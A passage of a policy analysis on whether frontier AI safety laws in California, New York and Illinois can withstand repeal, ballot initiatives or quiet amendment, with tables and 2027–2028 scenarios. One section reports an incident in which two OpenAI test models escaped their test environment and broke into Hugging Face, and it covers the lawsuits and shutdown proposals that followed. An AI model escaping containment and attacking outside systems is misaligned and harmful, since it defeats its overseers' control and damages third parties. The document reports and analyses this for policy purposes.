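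Opponents of entrenchment argue that voters in one year should not bind voters and legislators decades later, especially on a technical subject. The surety exemption illustrates the problem. Surety companies had evidence that their rates were stable and their market competitive, and every legislator who voted agreed to exempt them. The exemption may well have been good policy, but the court considered only whether it furthered the measure voters had passed in 1988.

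Since Proposition 103 passed, wildfires have also raised the cost of insuring California homes, and several large insurers have stopped selling new policies or left risky areas. The initiative has saved consumers more than $150 billion, according to United Policyholders' *The next big insurance fight headed to California's ballot*, but the insurers' withdrawals made even some of its old supporters wonder whether it still suits current conditions. In 2025 an insurance broker filed an initiative to repeal most of it, which experts told CalMatters was a long shot. Consumer Watchdog had filed a rival initiative, and the two sides withdrew both.

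Frontier AI is changing faster than home insurance. The computing threshold in the three state laws could be too low in a few years, or could miss dangerous models that need less computing. A law that fixed such a threshold and required a statewide vote to change it could regulate the wrong companies, which might also discredit the law and give its opponents a strong argument for repeal.

Supporters can answer that sponsors can protect a law's purpose and leave the numbers to a regulator. California's insurance commissioner responded to the wildfire crisis without an amendment to Proposition 103, issuing regulations that let insurers use models of future disasters in setting rates if they covered more homes in risky areas. Sellers (2026), in *A free-market think-tank says California's insurance fix is working*, reports that a free-market think tank judged the changes a success, though he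 thought brokers had reason for more caution. Balber objects to the regulator's freedom to make such changes, so sponsors who choose this flexibility also accept some risk.

The vote required to amend a law matters too. Proposition 24 lets legislators strengthen or repair the privacy law by ordinary majority but blocks changes that defeat its purpose. In *Amwest*, the California Supreme Court warned that if sponsors gave legislators no power to amend, nobody could correct even small drafting errors without an election.

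Another reply is that legislators rarely use their freedom to fix bad laws. Ragusa and Birkhead found that repeals in Congress depended mainly on whether the majority party was united and newly in power, and found little evidence that the repeals were meant to solve problems. Colorado's rewrite of its AI Act is a partial counterexample, since both sides agreed that parts of the original were unworkable, but legislators still dropped duties they could have repaired.

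The strongest objection to entrenchment is that anyone can use it. A purposes clause protects whatever purpose the sponsor wrote, and Proposition 22 gave ride-hailing companies a tougher amendment rule than any consumer or environmental law in this section. A safety group that persuaded voters to accept strict amendment clauses as normal would make it easier for an AI company to propose its own. Sponsors on either side could limit the harm by adding an expiry date, but the law would then need a new majority each time it expired, and by then the industry might be richer and better organized than when it lost.

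## Do the frontier AI laws have these protections?

None of the three frontier AI laws has a voter-approved clause that limits amendments, the protection with the best record against legislators. California, New York and Illinois all passed ordinary statutes, so a later majority can rewrite them. The table shows whether each law has that protection and the five others, based on the enacted text of SB 53 and the bill texts published by the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly.

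| Protection | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter approval and a strict amendment clause | No. It needed only a majority vote, and so does any amendment | No. Nothing in the act limits amendment | No. Nothing in the act limits amendment |
| Enforcer with its own money | No. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, and developers pay no fee | Partly. Large developers pay for a dedicated office that can write rules | Partly. Large developers pay the agency's costs, and penalties go to an Attorney General's fund |
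| Organized group paid or served | Barely. It protects a small number of safety employees | No. It has no audit duty and no whistleblower rules | Partly. Developers must hire outside auditors from 2028 |
| Private lawsuits | Only by safety employees over violations of their whistleblower rights | No. The act rules them out | No. The act rules them out |
| Costs already paid | Few. Developers have had to write documents, not buy equipment | None. It starts on January 1, 2027 | None. The first duties start on January 1, 2027, and audits a year later |
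| Modest duties | Yes. Developers follow plans they write themselves | Yes. It adds a filing every two years and a share of the office's costs | Mostly. The yearly audit costs more |

Modest duties are the only protection that all three laws clearly share, and the evidence that modest duties protect a law is weak. New York has the best-funded enforcement office, but legislators could end the charge that pays for it. The office can also fine a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement.

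SB 53 contains a small version of the fee rule that helped Proposition 103 survive. An employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees, and a court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues. Lawyers who take such cases have a reason to defend the fee rule. But they have few potential clients, because these protections cover only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents.

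SB 53 also includes plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, preferably at the University of California. The cluster could give researchers a reason to defend the law, but that section takes effect only once legislators fund it.

Two clauses make SB 53 easier to weaken than the table suggests:

- **Local rules.** SB 53 bars cities and counties from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and SB 315 reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. Full repeal would lift these bans. An amendment that removed the safety duties could leave them in place, so cities could not fill the gap.
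- **Federal contracts.** SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government. If a defense contract required secrecy about a model, the developer could argue that it no longer had to publish that model's test results.

### The break-in that SB 53 did not cover

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), California officials concluded that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, which counts a loss of control only if someone is hurt. OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway. Scott Wiener said Newsom should have signed the stronger SB 1047.

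On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. It was the first major AI lab to ask for changes to the law, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor those models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition closely fits the Hugging Face break-in, but it would leave out a model that shut down an outside system without exposing any data.

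OpenAI's position has changed since 2025, when it wanted exemptions from state rules. That year Anthropic endorsed the law, Meta praised it and Google stayed silent. None of this was a call for repeal, but it doesn't commit any of the companies to pay for the law's defense. In late September 2026, top AI executives met President Trump in Washington and endorsed an approach that favors self-regulation over government oversight, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). A company can ask California for a broader law while supporting a federal policy that would make state laws irrelevant.

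California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. SB 53 leaves duties under other state laws in place, so repealing it would not by itself stop the state from suing under those laws. While the case continues, it also makes OpenAI an awkward sponsor for any initiative against AI safety rules.

### What Newsom recommended and Becerra promised

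Governor Newsom responded to the summer's incidents with an executive order on September 18. It revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, including the idea of a "kill switch" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). In the order, Newsom also told agencies to speed up two new audit laws and to recommend further rules by mid-November.

The recommendations came out on November 18. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes them:

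- The state, not each company, would set baseline safety standards.
- Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment.
- Companies would report more kinds of incidents and prepare verified ways to shut a model down, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

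The report does not recommend imposing that cap immediately. AI Special Session, a grassroots campaign, wants legislators to impose it now.

None of this binds developers until legislators act. Four lawmakers have drafted bills based on the recommendations, according to *With Becerra in the wings* (Wolffe, 2026). Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development, and Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations. Newsom said on December 1 that he would issue another order so that agencies could prepare before the bills passed.

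Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January 2027, will probably decide what happens to them. In September, neither he nor his opponent Steve Hilton would commit to firm AI safety policies, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026). After winning, Becerra called Newsom's report a starting point and promised to move quickly on "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". He has not yet had to choose between that promise and his other legislative goals.

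As long as Becerra keeps to it, legislators are unlikely to repeal SB 53, since he could veto the bill. But stronger rules would give developers more reason to go to the ballot. If a law requiring independent testing delayed a model by six weeks, and the developer expected to earn $200 million a month from it, the delay would cost up to $300 million in sales, or 300 times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation. Spending $10 million on a petition drive makes little sense against the present law but could be worthwhile against one that caused such a delay.

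Opponents could also use a referendum to suspend the new powers until November 2028, unless legislators passed them as an urgency statute. A special session would speed up the bill but would not remove this risk.

### Who would defend the laws

Auditors are one possible source of support. Newsom signed two laws in September 2026 that could help build an auditing industry:

- SB 813 sets up a voluntary system in which the state recognizes independent organizations that assess AI models. The state must publish its criteria by May 1, 2027, according to Moses. A company that harms someone can point to its assessment in court, but the assessment does not settle whether the company is liable.
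- AB 1405 creates a registry for AI auditors from 2029, with standards for their independence.

Only Illinois will make frontier developers hire auditors, and auditors may not earn much from the work. If five developers each paid $2 million for a yearly audit, auditors would earn $10 million a year. The groups that defended California's road tax in 2018 spent an amount equal to about 0.8% of the tax's annual revenue. At the same rate, AI auditors would spend $80,000 defending the Illinois law.

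Auditors also benefit from audit requirements, whether state or federal. AVERI, the auditing group, praised both Newsom's recommendations and the FRONTIER Act in Congress. Auditors might not object to a federal law that displaced Illinois's SB 315 if it gave them more work.

SB 1119, California's new law on children's chatbots, has stronger built-in support because lawyers, parents and auditors all benefit from it. It requires independent child safety audits and lets a child who suffers actual harm sue. These groups might help defend SB 53 as part of a wider fight over AI rules, but they would keep those benefits if SB 53 were repealed.

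That leaves advocacy groups and sympathetic companies. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* lists SB 53's sponsors as Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that the Secure AI Project, Citizen Safe AI and the legal researchers at LawAI backed the November recommendations. Moses cites an estimate that only about 15 people work full-time on AI safety legislation in California. The advocacy groups can write bills and testify, but they would need money from unions or a donor such as Anthropic to run a statewide campaign.

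### How much early support a measure needs

A sponsor would commission polls before paying for signatures. Early results usually flatter a ballot measure, for several reasons:

- Pollsters often ask about an idea, while voters decide on a text. Almost everyone supports protecting children from harmful chatbots, yet child safety groups attacked OpenAI's initiative over its wording.
- Different objections persuade different people. If 60% support a measure and three arguments each turn a separate 4% of voters against it, support drops to 48%, although no argument convinced more than one voter in 25.
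- Undecided voters tend to choose no, as they did on Proposition 23.

The average losses of support that de Figueiredo and colleagues found allow a rough estimate of the starting point each side would need.

| Measure | Side with more than twice the money | Average loss of support | Early support needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry initiative to repeal SB 53 | Yes | 5 points | More than 55% |
| Safety group's initiative for stricter rules | No | 11 points | More than 61% |

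These averages come from few initiatives, so they are only a guide. They still suggest that a safety group should not assume 60% in an early poll is enough. Even a large majority in favor of "one clear national standard" would be weak evidence of support for a repeal, because some of those people would also want to keep SB 53 until that standard exists. The data center votes of November 2026, which nearly all went against the industry, are a better warning to a repeal's sponsor because people voted on actual proposals.

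### The calendar for 2027 and 2028

The four scenarios below depend on these dates.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | Becerra takes office. The RAISE Act and SB 315's first duties start, and California agencies issue their first reports on SB 53 |
| January 1, 2028 | Illinois's framework and audit duties start. New York's office must begin yearly reports that include any changes it recommends to the RAISE Act |
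| June 29, 2028 | California initiatives qualify for the ballot, unless sponsors have withdrawn them |
| November 7, 2028 | Californians vote |

The yearly reports could help either supporters or opponents of the law. An agency might recommend closing the gap that the Hugging Face break-in exposed, or raising a threshold that covers too many companies. Either recommendation would give legislators a reason to reopen the law.

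### A straight repeal initiative

A trade group or developer would need roughly $10 million for signatures and then tens of millions for advertising. It would ask voters to stop requiring AI companies to publish safety plans, two years after AI models broke out of a test and hacked another company. Its best argument would be that a federal standard had made SB 53 redundant, but such a standard would probably have displaced SB 53 already.

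Anthropic is the most likely large donor to the campaign against the measure, through Public First, which it already funds. Unions, children's advocates and the groups that sponsored SB 53 could supply better-known messengers. The campaign might not need to match the spending of the measure's backers, because voters with doubts would tend to vote no, which would keep the law.

A strict amendment clause would not protect SB 53 from a ballot measure, since it binds only legislators. No group would lose a lot of money if SB 53 were repealed, whereas construction companies would have if voters had repealed the road tax.

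The industry would also gain little from a plain repeal. The duties it would remove cost developers little, and legislators could pass a new safety law in 2029. A repeal would be worth more if SB 53 included mandatory testing and shutdown powers by then.

### A weaker substitute written by industry

A sponsor could avoid both problems by writing a replacement. The replacement might still require developers to publish safety plans, add a popular protection for children or whistleblowers, and treat developers as compliant if they followed some other set of rules.

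Legislators have already considered language of this kind. Another frontier AI bill in the Illinois General Assembly would treat developers as meeting one of the bill's duties if they agreed to follow the European Union's safety requirements or signed an agreement with a federal agency. The bill would also require a developer's safety protocol to be substantially similar to what the bill itself called for. An industry drafter could drop that condition and keep the rest. A company could then comply with California's law by signing an agreement that a federal administration had written to be easy to meet.

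The petition would cost about as much as a repeal petition, and the campaign would probably be easier. The sponsor could use "AI safety" in its advertisements and recruit a respected partner, as OpenAI did with Common Sense Media in January 2026. If the measure also declared itself the only state law on frontier models and required a large majority to amend it, it would block both SB 53's existing rules and Becerra's stronger ones. Developers would gain more from this than from any other scenario.

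Opponents would be harder to unite. Safety groups and unions would probably fight the measure, but a company that endorsed SB 53 might decide that a mild, permanent law suited it. Voters would also have to understand why a measure that appears to regulate AI would weaken the rules.

SB 53 lacks the protection of a funded rival measure. A safety group could qualify a stricter initiative with its own competing-measure clause, though the initiative would need more yes votes than the industry's measure. Even putting SB 53's present text on the ballot would help, since it would give voters who like regulation a stronger option. None of SB 53's sponsors has shown that it can raise the money for a petition.

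### A withdrawal deal in June 2028

Developers could qualify the substitute in the spring of 2028 and offer to withdraw it by June 29 in return for a bill, without ever intending to hold a vote.

A compromise might draw on the new audit laws. Legislators could drop state testing and let a developer meet the standards by hiring an organization recognized under SB 813. The governor could present this as the independent verification he promised, and auditors would gain customers. Developers would avoid the stronger parts of the November recommendations, including emergency shutdown powers. A second possibility is a delay of two or three years, during which developers could release several generations of models.

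The developers would need only to pay for signatures and have enough money on hand to make a campaign believable. Becerra could refuse to give in, as Newsom did with the sponsors of the billionaire tax. It is hard to predict whether he would do so in a month when he also had to settle the state budget.

The resistance would have to be ready before the talks began, as the trial lawyers were when they bargained with Uber. Safety groups could prepare by securing pledges in 2027 from Anthropic, unions or wealthy individuals. Sympathetic legislators could also keep advancing a tougher bill, so that developers would risk a stricter law if the talks failed.

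A strict amendment clause would help more in this scenario than in the first two. A withdrawal deal works only if legislators can deliver the bill they promise. If voters had approved SB 53 with a clause allowing only changes that furthered its purposes, a court could strike down a deal that weakened it, as happened with Proposition 103. SB 53 has no such clause, so legislators can bargain away any part of it.

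This is probably the most likely way for an industry ballot campaign to weaken California's rules, because it costs the least and the sponsors can still go to the ballot if the talks fail.

### Quiet amendment in Albany or Springfield

New York and Illinois have no initiative process that could change or repeal these laws, so a company would need a bill to pass both houses and be signed by the governor. This can happen quickly. On January 6, 2026, New York legislators introduced a bill to rewrite the RAISE Act, and Governor Hochul signed it 80 days later, on March 27, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

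Developers seem to have less need to rewrite the RAISE Act again, since it now closely matches California's law. Their main target would probably be the New York office's power to write rules, which lets it require more reports without a new law. A clause limiting that power could pass inside a much longer bill. The office would be one of the act's remaining allies in Albany, but it could not easily campaign against the governor's own bill because it reports to the state's financial regulator, whom the governor chooses.

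Illinois has more to lose. SB 315 passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026). Even if all eight representatives who did not vote for the bill backed repeal, 52 of its supporters would have to change sides. Those supporters could much more easily agree to postpone the audits, because they could say that they still believed in auditing but that the profession was not ready, an objection TechNet had already raised in committee.

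The 2027 session is the best time for developers to ask for changes to the audit requirement, because no company will have paid for an audit, hired staff to manage one or received a bad result. Colorado's legislature delayed and then replaced its AI Act before anyone had complied. After 2028, developers will have spent money on audits, but that spending would protect the requirement less than a factory's filter protects a pollution rule, because a yearly fee is easy to stop paying.

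Stopping such an amendment costs far less than fighting a ballot measure. A few lobbyists and a public statement from Anthropic or OpenAI, which both endorsed SB 315 with its audit requirement, might be enough. However, someone would have to notice the change in time and persuade the companies to defend a requirement that applies to them. The auditors would have the clearest reason to object, but in 2027 they will not yet have earned anything from the law.
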